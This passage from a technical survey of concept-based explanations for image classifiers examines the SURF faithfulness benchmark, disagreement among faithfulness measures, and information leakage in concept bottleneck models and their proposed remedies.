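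- The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the reasoning a reader would have to do to get from the explanation to the prediction.
- It should use everything in the explanation, including the concept importances. Otherwise wrong importances would go unnoticed.
- The measure should compare all the outputs, not just the predicted or correct class.

Neither earlier surrogate meets these demands. Both predict indirectly through the full activation, ignore the concept importances and check only one class. ConceptSHAP's surrogate also contains a small network with about a million learned parameters, so no reader could imitate its calculations.

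### How SURF computes its errors

Kumar and Ahuja's own measure is called SURF, for Surrogate Faithfulness. It builds on the fact that the last layer of a classifier already has the form of a concept explanation. Apart from a constant, the layer computes each logit by multiplying the activation h by the class weights w. Splitting w into its length and its direction gives

h · w = (h · w/|w|) × |w|

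The first factor is a concept score for the direction of the class weights, and the second is its importance. SURF treats every explanation in the same way:

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ pᵢₖ

Here ŷᵢ is the estimated logit of class i, pᵢₖ is the score of that class's concept k in the picture, and αᵢₖ is the concept's importance. In the toy zebra network, the estimated logit for "zebra" is the 3.2 calculated earlier from stripes and grass, so the error is the missing 1.8.

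SURF averages such errors over all classes and pictures to get a logit error. It also converts both sets of logits into probabilities and computes a probability error:

probability error = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

In this formula, pᵢ is the network's probability for class i and p̂ᵢ is the probability from the explanation. Suppose the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the explanation gives 0.95, 0.05 and 0. The differences are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.1, which add up to 0.7, and half of that is the probability error, 0.35. A test that compared only the top class would show perfect agreement, even though the second class's probability falls from 0.3 to 0.05.

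The two errors compensate for each other's weaknesses. The probability error always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easy to interpret, but it mostly reflects the most likely classes. The logit error counts every class equally, but its scale differs between networks, and when there are many classes, a mistake about the predicted class barely changes the average.

### A check with random explanations

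Nobody knows the true faithfulness of a real explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on artificial explanations whose order is clear in advance. They used a ResNet-50 that they had trained further on Caltech-101, a collection of pictures of 101 kinds of object. Their perfect explanation has one concept per class and takes its direction and importance straight from the network's last layer. A second explanation keeps these directions but has random importances between 0 and 1. In a third, the directions are random as well. A good measure should find no error in the perfect explanation and larger errors as the randomness increases. These are the probability errors, averaged over ten runs:

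| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP, trained to match probabilities | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ConceptSHAP, trained to match logits | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

Only SURF passes the test. ICE's surrogate can't detect random importances because it doesn't use importances. With one version of ConceptSHAP's surrogate, the completely random explanation scored far better than the perfect one. The random explanation's low error on probabilities was misleading, because its logit error was 168, compared with about 2 for the perfect explanation.

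The check also showed that counting how often the top class agrees is a weak measure. Even with random importances, SURF's estimates had the same top class as the network for 97.5% of the pictures.

Passing this check is a minimum requirement. The perfect explanation has exactly the form that SURF assumes, so its error had to be 0. The check also includes no case like the ship example, where an explanation is orderly and plausible but names the wrong concept. A measure could rank random explanations correctly and still fail to detect that kind of fault.

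### The benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods: CDISCO, ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP, MCD, HU-MCD and a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each had five concepts per output. They fitted the concepts on training pictures and measured the errors on new ones. For the same ResNet-50, the results were:

| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Same top class | Agreement on the order of classes |
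|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| SAE | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% | 0.366 |

The last column is a rank correlation, which is 1 when the explanation and the network rank all 101 classes in the same order and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

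Five of the seven methods look good by the older standard of matching the top class, and ICE is almost perfect. But the probability errors of CRAFT and ConceptSHAP are hardly better than the completely random explanation's 0.883, and CDISCO's is worse. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods, including the SAE, is faithful to the network.

The SAE also had the lowest logit and probability errors on two other image classifiers, VGG11 and InceptionV3, but Kumar and Ahuja's appendix shows that its results were weaker there. Its probability error was 0.567 on VGG11 and 0.226 on InceptionV3, and it matched the top class for 62.4% and 72.0% of pictures respectively. MCD matched the top class more often on both networks (83.3% and 89.1%).

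Two further tasks used pictures of faces. In one, a network predicted which of a list of attributes each face had. MCD's explanations matched 96.6% of these predictions, the SAE's 81.9%, ICE's 76.1%, ConceptSHAP's and CDISCO's about 51%, and CRAFT's 19.6%. In the other task, a network estimated people's ages with an average error of 5.14 years. Estimates rebuilt from the SAE differed from the network's by an average of 3.67 years, and those from CDISCO by 32.6 years. The other methods were not suitable for this task, some because they need non-negative activations.

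Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons for the poor results. Most of the methods fit a separate set of concepts to the pictures of each class, and these concepts describe pictures of other classes badly. Most methods also don't require their concepts to reproduce the logits. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can account for the whole logit, but only by counting the residual, which SURF leaves out.

### More concepts don't always help

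Adding concepts to an explanation gives the reader more to take in, but it did not reliably make the explanation more faithful. Kumar and Ahuja fitted each method with increasing numbers of concepts and measured the two errors again on the object pictures. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the errors. The SAE improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and their gains soon levelled off.

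For ICE, this seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that fidelity generally improved with more concepts. But they measured the logit error only for the correct class after rebuilding the activation. More concepts fitted to pictures of goldfinches should describe goldfinches better, but they need not improve the estimated goldfinch logit for a picture of a car.

Grobrügge and colleagues found HU-MCD more faithful than MCD in a deletion test. The SURF test gives the same result when there are only a few concepts, but MCD becomes more faithful than HU-MCD as the number grows.

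Earlier researchers chose the number of concepts more or less arbitrarily, such as 10 for ICE and 25 for ACE and CRAFT. Kumar and Ahuja suggest adding concepts only until the errors level off. This is sensible for MCD and HU-MCD, but it gives little guidance for methods whose errors barely change. If extra concepts don't improve faithfulness, the limits of human memory are a good reason to keep the list short.

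### How far the verdict holds

The benchmark shows convincingly that matching the top class is a weak test, but its stronger conclusion, that all seven methods are unfaithful, depends on several choices.

SURF needs a logit for every class, so it applies the goldfinch concepts to pictures of cars, chairs and everything else. As a result, 100 of the 101 terms in each picture's logit error concern classes other than the one the network predicted. ICE and CRAFT were designed to explain a class using pictures of that class, and a user would normally see only the five concepts for the predicted class, not all 505. There is a good argument for including the other classes, since a probability depends on all the logits, and someone who wants to know why the network chose "goldfinch" over "canary" needs both. But an explanation can be accurate about goldfinches and still get a poor SURF score. Reporting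 the error for the predicted class separately would show how often this happens, but the benchmark doesn't do this.

The treatment of importances is a more serious problem, especially for CRAFT. SURF multiplies each concept score by its importance as though the importance were a weight in a sum. CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which measure a concept's share of the variation in the output. In the toy zebra network, stripes had a score of 2.6 and an index of 0.87, and grass had a score of 2 and an index of 0.13. SURF would compute

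2.6 × 0.87 + 2 × 0.13 = 2.52

The two concepts actually contribute 5.2 and −2, or 3.2 together. SURF's estimate is too low, and it wrongly counts grass in favour of "zebra". Doubling all the network's weights for "zebra" would double its logit but leave the Sobol indices and SURF's estimate unchanged.

An explanation can have a very high probability error just because its logits are on the wrong scale. Suppose a network with 101 classes gives one class a logit of 6.7 and the others 0, which makes the first class about 89% likely. If an explanation reproduces every logit at a quarter of its size, it gives that class a probability of about 5%. The probability error is then 0.84, close to that of a random explanation, even though the classes are in the right order. This may be why CRAFT matched the top class for 90.6% of pictures but still had a probability error of 0.878.

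CRAFT's concept scores and Sobol indices are never negative, so their products can't add up to a negative logit, even when the network's own logit for a class is strongly negative. This could explain CRAFT's 19.6% on the face attributes. If its estimated logits were almost always positive, it would predict "present" nearly every time and agree with the network only when the network did the same. Always predicting "absent" would then agree with the network about 80% of the time, more often than ICE and almost as often as the SAE.

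ConceptSHAP has a similar problem, because its Shapley values divide up a completeness score and are not weights for logits either. By contrast, Kumar and Ahuja set the importances for MCD and HU-MCD to the exact weights that the last layer gives each direction. For ICE, they report using TCAV. This could mean the derivative, which is the exact weight at this layer, or the share of pictures with a positive derivative, which would always be 0 or 1 here. A fairer comparison of the concepts themselves would give every method exact weights, but the benchmark doesn't include such a comparison.

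SURF's penalty is justified when a reader can't combine an explanation's numbers into a prediction, because this is a real limitation. But the numbers may still describe the network accurately, as a Sobol index can when it measures how much a concept contributes to variation in the network's output.

Some of CRAFT's developers had already moved away from Sobol indices for the last layer. In their 2023 follow-up, Fel and colleagues proved that ranking concepts by their signed contribution to the logit gives the best possible results in deletion tests at this layer. Four standard importance measures produce this ranking, but the Sobol index does not. If three concepts contribute 5, −2 and 1, the Sobol index ranks the −2 concept second because it squares the contributions, even though removing that concept raises the logit. Fel and colleagues used one of the four measures, Integrated Gradients,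 in the rest of their study. None of the seven methods' developers appears to have published a reply to the SURF benchmark.

Five-concept explanations also aren't equivalent across methods. An MCD concept can contain dozens of directions, each with its own exact weight, so a five-concept explanation may have a couple of hundred weights per class. The SAE learned 505 concepts from pictures of all classes and used the five most suitable for each activation, which also avoided applying one class's concepts to another's pictures. Practical difficulties may have affected other results. The code for CDISCO's importances was not available, so Kumar and Ahuja wrote their own. For ConceptSHAP, they adapted another group's program and limited the search to 100 concepts, and they expect a larger number would have made it more faithful.

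Finally, SURF applies only to a network's last layer, and Kumar and Ahuja name earlier layers as important future work. The last layer is the simplest part of the network, so large errors there are a bad sign for the explanations. Small errors would be only mildly reassuring, because nearly all of the computation happens before that layer.

SURF compares only outputs, even at the last layer. The perfect explanation in the random check has one concept per class, such as "whatever the network classifies as a goldfinch", and would teach a reader nothing. The two factorisations in the ICE example, which explained the same logit in opposite ways, would both have a SURF error of 0. Kumar and Ahuja recommend combining SURF with a study of how well people understand the concepts. That would rule out the useless explanation but wouldn't determine which of the two factorisations describes the network.

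Other researchers measure the steps that SURF leaves out. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) examines the step from the picture to the concepts. It alters regions of a picture, records how confidence in each concept changes, and fits a surrogate, XGBoost, to these changes. XGBoost combines many decision trees and would not meet Kumar and Ahuja's requirement of simplicity. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues argue that existing measures often neglect how well an explanation communicates its concepts to users. They use language models in place of users and test how well these can predict the output of the model being explained from the explanation.

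### Is there one right measure?

SURF's two error measures can rank methods differently. On VGG11, MCD had a much lower logit error than ICE (1.95 against 3.58) but a higher probability error (0.738 against 0.616). Which method is more faithful to this network depends on which error one considers more important.

In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) found broader disagreement when they studied concepts in language models. They compared seven measures of faithfulness, all of which alter an activation and record the effect on the output. Some remove the concept, and others increase it very slightly. The effect can be a change in the model's training loss, its overall prediction or the logit of one word. They applied the measures to 200 concepts, half of them single units of the network and half from a sparse autoencoder.

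One measure, the effect of a tiny increase on the loss, was too inconsistent between sets of text to be useful. The other six were reliable, but the average correlation between them was only about 0.5. On the scale Li and colleagues used, this means two measures put about three quarters of concept pairs in the same order, on average. Measures that altered the activation in the same way, or recorded the same kind of effect, agreed more closely, so part of the agreement may come from the shared procedure. The main results come from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, though GPT-2 gave similar results.

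These correlations can't show which measure is right. If there is a single correct answer, some of the measures must be poor estimates of it. But Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that "accurately reflects the model's behaviour" is an incomplete requirement, because an explanation can imply several different claims about a model. Each measure tests one of these claims, so the measures can disagree without any of them being wrong.

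They show this with a small invented model that has four yes-or-no features and gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Three explanations assign different importances to the features, and therefore differ in which two they rank highest:

| Two top features | Error in predicting the effect of removing one feature | Fall in score when only the top two remain | Fall in score without the top two |
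|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Lower numbers are better in the second and third columns, but higher numbers are better in the last, because removing important features should lower the score. Each measure ranks a different explanation first. The numbers are all exact, so more data or more careful measurement wouldn't change this.

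Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on what the explanation is for. Their main example is the notice in which American lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values, which ConceptSHAP also uses, split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. The Shapley values divide up the score correctly but don't give the applicant the most useful advice.

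Shanklin and colleagues studied only explanations that score or select the features of an input, and say only that a similar analysis may extend to other kinds. Such an analysis seems to fit the dispute over CRAFT. SURF tests whether scores and importances add up to the logits of all classes, which matters for understanding why a network confuses two classes. Sobol indices show which concepts cause the most variation in one class's logit, which may be enough for someone looking for a suspicious concept, such as human hands in pictures of frogs.

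However, choosing a measure to suit the purpose may not settle every dispute about concepts. Shanklin and colleagues mention a stricter view, that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation uses the concepts in it. All eight criteria they analyse compare the model's outputs instead, as SURF does. Whether a network uses hulls to recognise ships is a question about its internal computation, and none of these measures provides the evidence needed to answer it.

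## Concept bottleneck models and information leakage

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) computes its output from its concept predictions alone, which is supposed to guarantee that the concepts in an explanation are the ones the model uses. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived this older design for modern image networks. The design's main weakness is information leakage, where a concept prediction carries information beyond the concept it is named after.

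### Predicting through named concepts

A CBM needs training pictures with two kinds of label: the answer, such as a bird's species, and the concepts present, such as a yellow belly. Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network and resize one of its layers so that it has exactly one number per concept. The part up to that layer is the concept predictor, g, and the part after it is the label predictor, f. They compared three ways to train the two parts:

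- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and fits f to the true concepts, so f never encounters g's predictions until the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to the concepts that g predicts.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. A small λ gives the concepts little weight.

People can also correct a concept's predicted value while the model is in use, which researchers call an intervention. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur in a knee X-ray is an artefact, she changes that concept's value, and f recalculates the severity of the arthritis.

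The argument for CBMs is that the picture can affect the output only through the concept predictions, so anyone can test a claim such as "without the narrow joint space, the model would not have predicted severe arthritis" by changing one number. Koh and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods such as TCAV don't allow this, because knowing a direction that detects a concept well isn't enough to change that concept alone. Linear classifiers fitted to an ordinary bird-classification network also got about 9% of the concepts wrong, compared with about 3% for the CBMs.

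The 2020 experiments used 36,369 knee X-rays labeled with ten clinical concepts, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species labeled with 112 concepts. The X-ray models predicted a severity grade from 0 to 3.

| Model | Typical error in the X-ray grade | Share of bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

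The bottleneck did not increase error on the X-rays, but increased it by a few percentage points on the birds. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. CBMs also made fewer errors than the ordinary network when Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto different backgrounds from those in training. The joint CBM misidentified the species 48.2% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary network.

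Replacing the concept predictions with the true values made one joint X-ray model, trained with λ = 0.01, slightly worse. If the predictions had encoded only the named concepts, the true values should have helped.

### How a correct concept can carry a hidden message

Suppose a model has a single concept, yellow belly, and has to distinguish two equally common species that both have yellow bellies. The concept predictor gives 0.9 for every bird of species A and 0.8 for every bird of species B. Both scores correctly indicate "present", so concept accuracy is perfect. But the label predictor can use a threshold of 0.85 to classify every bird correctly.

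The explanation for both birds is "yellow belly". The actual difference might be the shape of the head or the colour of the background, but the reader cannot tell which. Corrections also stop working. If an expert confirms that both birds have yellow bellies and sets both scores to 1, the model labels every bird as species A, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage using mutual information. The mutual information I(a; b) is the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and the entropy H(b) is the total uncertainty about b. For a concept i with true value cᵢ and predicted value ĉᵢ, the leakage about the task is

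max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where y is the correct answer. In the example, the uncertainty about the species is 1 bit. The true concept is always "present", so it provides 0 bits about the species, while the predicted score provides the full 1 bit. The leakage is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value.

Leakage between concepts has a similar definition:

max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

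This measure is positive if two predicted concepts carry more information about each other than the true concepts do. Yellow bellies and black wings may occur together in real birds, and a model should reflect that. But if the score for yellow belly also rises slightly whenever the wings are black, it partly measures wing color.

Accuracy figures may not reveal these problems. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on computer-generated shapes, both of which predicted concepts and labels with 100% accuracy. When given the true concepts, one model matched the accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate. Across eight datasets, the correlation between this shortfall and task leakage ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

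The shortfall can miss leakage. In the two-species example it is 0, because a label predictor trained on the true concept would also be right only half the time. Parisini and colleagues conclude that poor results after corrections are a sure sign of leakage in a CBM, but good results don't rule it out.

They also trace leakage to features of the design. Leakage increased when λ was small and when the concept scores could express more than the yes-or-no labels required. Removing some of the concepts that the task depends on increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a label predictor too simple for the true relationship between concepts and answers increased it in 7 of 9.

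### Early demonstrations

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) reported leakage soon after the first CBMs appeared, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They trained X-ray models with only one of the ten concepts at a time. Predicting the grade from the true value of a single concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80. Joint CBMs trained with a single concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten. The number meant to represent one clinical sign therefore carried much of the information about the grade. Independent and sequential models had errors closer to those from the true concept values, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only scheme that works as intended.

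Joint training encourages leakage because extra information in the concepts lowers the error in the answer. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage also occurs when the concept predictor is trained first, without reference to the task. They used handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", then removed every four and five from the data. Both concepts were therefore always absent, and their true values could not help tell odd digits from even ones. A label predictor that used the concept predictor's scores was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

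This works because a score such as 0.02 or 0.1 reflects how far a picture is from the concept's boundary. A nine may look more like a four than a two does, so the score for "is a four" also contains information about which other digit the picture shows.

A second experiment tested what happens when a concept is missing. The answer was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated facts were true, but the model had concepts for only two of the facts. When exactly one of those two is true, the answer depends on the third. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a network given the true values of the two facts scored 0.875. The joint CBM scored 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third fact. Adding an extra, unlabelled number to the bottleneck didn't reliably solve the problem, because the number didn't consistently represent the missing fact.

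### Do the concepts respond to the right part of the picture?

A model's prediction of leg colour should depend on the legs. Margeloiu and colleagues checked this with heatmaps and found that the bird models' predictions of leg colour didn't respond to the legs, while their predictions of wing pattern responded to the whole bird. The same was true of independently trained models. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), the heatmaps again often covered the whole bird or an unrelated part such as the eye. One concept, a dagger-shaped bill, did seem to depend on the bill, but other concepts for the same picture depended on the same region.

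The bird labels probably explain much of this. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concepts by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow received that label. A network can then identify a crow from its beak and predict black wings without using the wing pixels. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) supports this explanation. A chest X-ray model trained with labels assigned by class in this way produced very similar heatmaps for all its concepts, while other models in the study used clearly different features for different concepts.

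This evidence has two limits. First, heatmaps can be unreliable, as the tests with untrained networks showed, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing heatmap methods are poorly suited to CBMs. Second, using the wrong part of the picture is a different fault from leakage. A score for yellow belly could depend only on the belly and still leak the species through the exact shade of yellow. A model could also infer leg colour from the beak and output a plain "yes" that carries no extra information. The explanation would then be right about how the model gets from concepts to species but misleading about how it gets from the picture to the concepts.

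### Is there a bottleneck at all?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage results from the CBM training objective. The objective rewards a concept score for containing all the information about its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. A score could even encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

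A Minimal CBM adds a penalty for anything in the score that the true concept can't predict. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty grows with the squared distance between the score and its target. The model also adds random noise to every score. In the yellow-belly example, the penalty pulls the scores of both species towards 3, and the noise hides the small differences that remain.

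Leakage was measured on selected properties of the pictures that had no concept label, as the share of uncertainty about them that the scores removed beyond what the true concepts already revealed. The table compares an ordinary CBM with a Minimal CBM that has the strongest penalty tested. MPI3D and Shapes3D are datasets of simple scenes, and the task is to identify an object's shape.

| Pictures | Leakage, CBM | Leakage, Minimal CBM | Accuracy, CBM | Accuracy, Minimal CBM |
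|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the simple scenes, the labelled concepts carry little information about shape, so nearly all of the CBM's accuracy came from leakage. Its scores also retained information that was useless for the task, and in Shapes3D they accounted for 20.6% of the uncertainty about the viewing angle. The evidence is weaker for real photographs. The penalty hardly reduced leakage on CIFAR-10, and the reduction on birds was close to the variation between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage remains difficult to remove completely for varied pictures.

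The measure can also miss leakage about the answer itself. With a weaker penalty, the Minimal CBM's leakage on Shapes3D was only 2.5%, but it still identified every shape correctly. The unlabelled properties in that test were the colours of the floor and walls, so the scores had lost most of the information about those colours but must have kept plenty about the shape.

### Hard concepts

A simpler remedy is to round each concept prediction to 0 or 1 before the label predictor uses it. Rounded predictions are called hard concepts, and unrounded ones, such as 0.8, are called soft concepts. Rounding turns both yellow-belly scores into 1, so the label predictor can no longer use the difference between them. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested both kinds on data whose concepts were uninformative by design. Accuracy was high with soft concepts but fell to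 about 50%, the expected level, with hard ones.

Researchers disagree about whether this fully prevents leakage. Parisini and colleagues state that hard CBMs, by which they mean models with both hard concepts and independent training, can't leak by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even hard concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about the data. For instance, a concept predictor might wrongly predict "no yellow belly" for every bird of species B. Each rounded concept carries at most one bit, but a hundred of them with systematic mistakes can carry a great deal of information. Independent training doesn't remove these mistakes, but it prevents the label predictor from learning to exploit them.

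Hard models lose accuracy, especially when the concepts don't determine the answer. In the experiments by Almudévar and colleagues, a hard model that also models relationships between concepts reached 75.5% accuracy on birds, compared with 77.6% for the soft CBM. On Shapes3D it reached 29.7%, compared with 100%. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes a separate hard channel that Havasi and colleagues proposed to recover some of this accuracy by carrying information the concepts lack. The channel reduces leakage into the named concepts, but part of the prediction then bypasses them.

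### f-CBM: a penalty on measured leakage

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) introduces f-CBM, which handles text and pictures together and includes the leakage measure in training. Training minimises the errors in the answer and the concepts, plus the square of the task leakage, which is calculated without the lower limit of 0. The label predictor also replaces the usual weighted sum with a learned curve for each pair of concept and class. A concept can therefore stop adding to a class once it is strong enough, and there is less need for distorted concept scores.

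In a test on news articles with photographs, the penalty reduced task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. Using curves instead of weights reduced leakage from 0.208 to 0.145 and halved the error in the concepts. The full model compares with independent training as follows, for a smaller and a larger version of the underlying network:

| Data and network | Accuracy without concepts | Independent CBM: accuracy, leakage | f-CBM: accuracy, leakage |
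|---|---|---|---|
| News, smaller | 98.5% | 97.3%, 0.027 | 97.7%, 0.005 |
| News, larger | 98.5% | 97.9%, 0.025 | 98.2%, 0.004 |
| Birds, smaller | 91.3% | 66.2%, 0.032 | 79.3%, 0.026 |
| Birds, larger | 95.8% | 72.3%, 0.025 | 85.3%, 0.045 |

On the news articles, f-CBM nearly eliminated leakage with almost no loss in performance. On the birds, it scored at least ten percentage points below the network without concepts, and with the larger network it leaked more than the independent CBM. In the intervention test on news articles, f-CBM was the only model that kept improving as the researchers corrected more concepts.

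These low figures depend on what counts as the true concept. For both news and birds, a program scored each concept by how similar the text or picture was to the concept's name, so the values lie on a scale. If such a program rated yellow belly at 0.9 for species A and 0.8 for species B, a CBM that copied those values would have a measured leakage of 0, even though its label predictor could use the same threshold as before.

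The penalty also checks concepts one at a time. Suppose two concept scores each vary at random between 0.8 and 0.9, but they always match for species A and always differ for species B. Neither score alone helps predict the species, so the measured task leakage is 0, but the two scores together identify it exactly.

### Concept embedding models

Some researchers went in the opposite direction and gave each concept more room. Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, wanted to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and explanation when concept labels are scarce. Their model computes two lists of numbers for each concept, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

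p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻

A person corrects a concept by setting p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two lists. The model computes new lists for each picture, so they can contain much more than the concept. In the yellow-belly example, v⁺ could encode the species, and setting p to 1 for both birds would not remove that information.

Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero report accuracy at least as good as that of networks without concepts, and larger gains from corrections than with ordinary CBMs. Parisini and colleagues argue that this accuracy depends heavily on leakage. They point out that removing up to 90% of the bird concepts leaves it essentially unchanged, which would be hard to explain if the predictions depended mainly on the named concepts.

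Parisini and colleagues also question the gains from corrections. During training, the model sometimes receives the true value of p, so it can learn to store more information about the answer in whichever list matches the truth. An expert who later corrects "yellow belly" also gives the label predictor extra clues about the species. They found this effect on the bird data and one artificial dataset, but not on three others. Where it occurs, gains from corrections are poor evidence that the model uses the concept as a person would.

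### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because real concept sets are nearly always incomplete. A model without leakage cannot use information about the answer that is in the picture but missing from the labelled concepts. Faced with the same problem, Parisini and colleagues instead consider a task unsuitable for a concept-based model if no label predictor can do well with the true concepts and no further concept labels are available.

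Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra information R must supply what the concepts C lack, and the information about each concept must stay in the part of the model that a correction changes. To encourage this, he adds a loss term for the error in the answer when all the concepts have their true values. If corrections leave R intact and the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest achievable value of this loss is

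H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

This is the uncertainty about the answer Y that remains given both C and R. The data determine H(Y | C), so the only way to reduce the loss further is to make R more informative. The formula doesn't guarantee that the concepts stay in their assigned positions. Espinosa Zarlenga expects them to anyway, because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from where the correction puts it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

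He tested the idea on birds with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model had 500 additional unlabelled numbers in its bottleneck, and the other was an independent CBM:

| | Leaky model | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on species | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Quality of concept predictions (100% is perfect) | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The leaky model also responded better to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in both models' label predictors and found that on average 4.3 were the same. Two independent CBMs trained from different starting points shared 4.5, while the leaky model trained without the new loss term shared only 2.0. He concludes that the leaky model is no less interpretable by the usual measures.

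Comparing the weights doesn't show how much the model relies on its concepts. Suppose the five largest weights are all 2 and belong to concepts, while each of the 500 unlabelled numbers has a weight of 0.1. If all the values are 1, the five concepts contribute 10 and the unlabelled numbers contribute 50. The accuracies also imply that the leaky model was right, and the independent CBM wrong, on at least a quarter of the pictures, so the extra information probably decided the answer for many birds.

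Espinosa Zarlenga responds to such objections by arguing that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions when the concepts are incomplete. That seems to confuse the model's prediction with the correct answer. An independent CBM with hard concepts may misclassify half the birds, but its list of concepts fully determines which species it predicts. When it is wrong, the list can't explain why the bird really belongs to another species.

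He is more convincing when he says that critics often call leaky models "uninterpretable" without defining the term. A partial explanation from an accurate model can be more useful than a complete one from a model that is usually wrong. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position. It accepts well-controlled leakage about the task when the concepts are incomplete, but considers leakage between concepts always undesirable.

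### What evidence would decide

Part of the disagreement is about what the concepts are for. If they are meant to let an expert improve a prediction, the bird results favour well-trained leaky models. If they are meant to be the reasons for the prediction, accuracy after corrections doesn't show whether they are. A more direct test is to change the leaked information while keeping the concepts fixed. In a model with separate unlabelled numbers, researchers could swap those numbers between two birds with the same concepts. The concepts would be a good explanation despite the leakage if the swap rarely changed the predicted species, but not if it usually did.

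Leaky models also need testing on pictures that differ from the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage can severely reduce the benefit of corrections on such pictures, and that the leaked information may include accidental associations. He leaves these associations aside as a general problem of neural networks. But the concept list was supposed to show users what the model responds to, and it fails to do so if they read "yellow belly" when the model is responding to the background. Koh and colleagues' pictures of birds on new backgrounds would be a suitable test for both leaky and non-leaky models.

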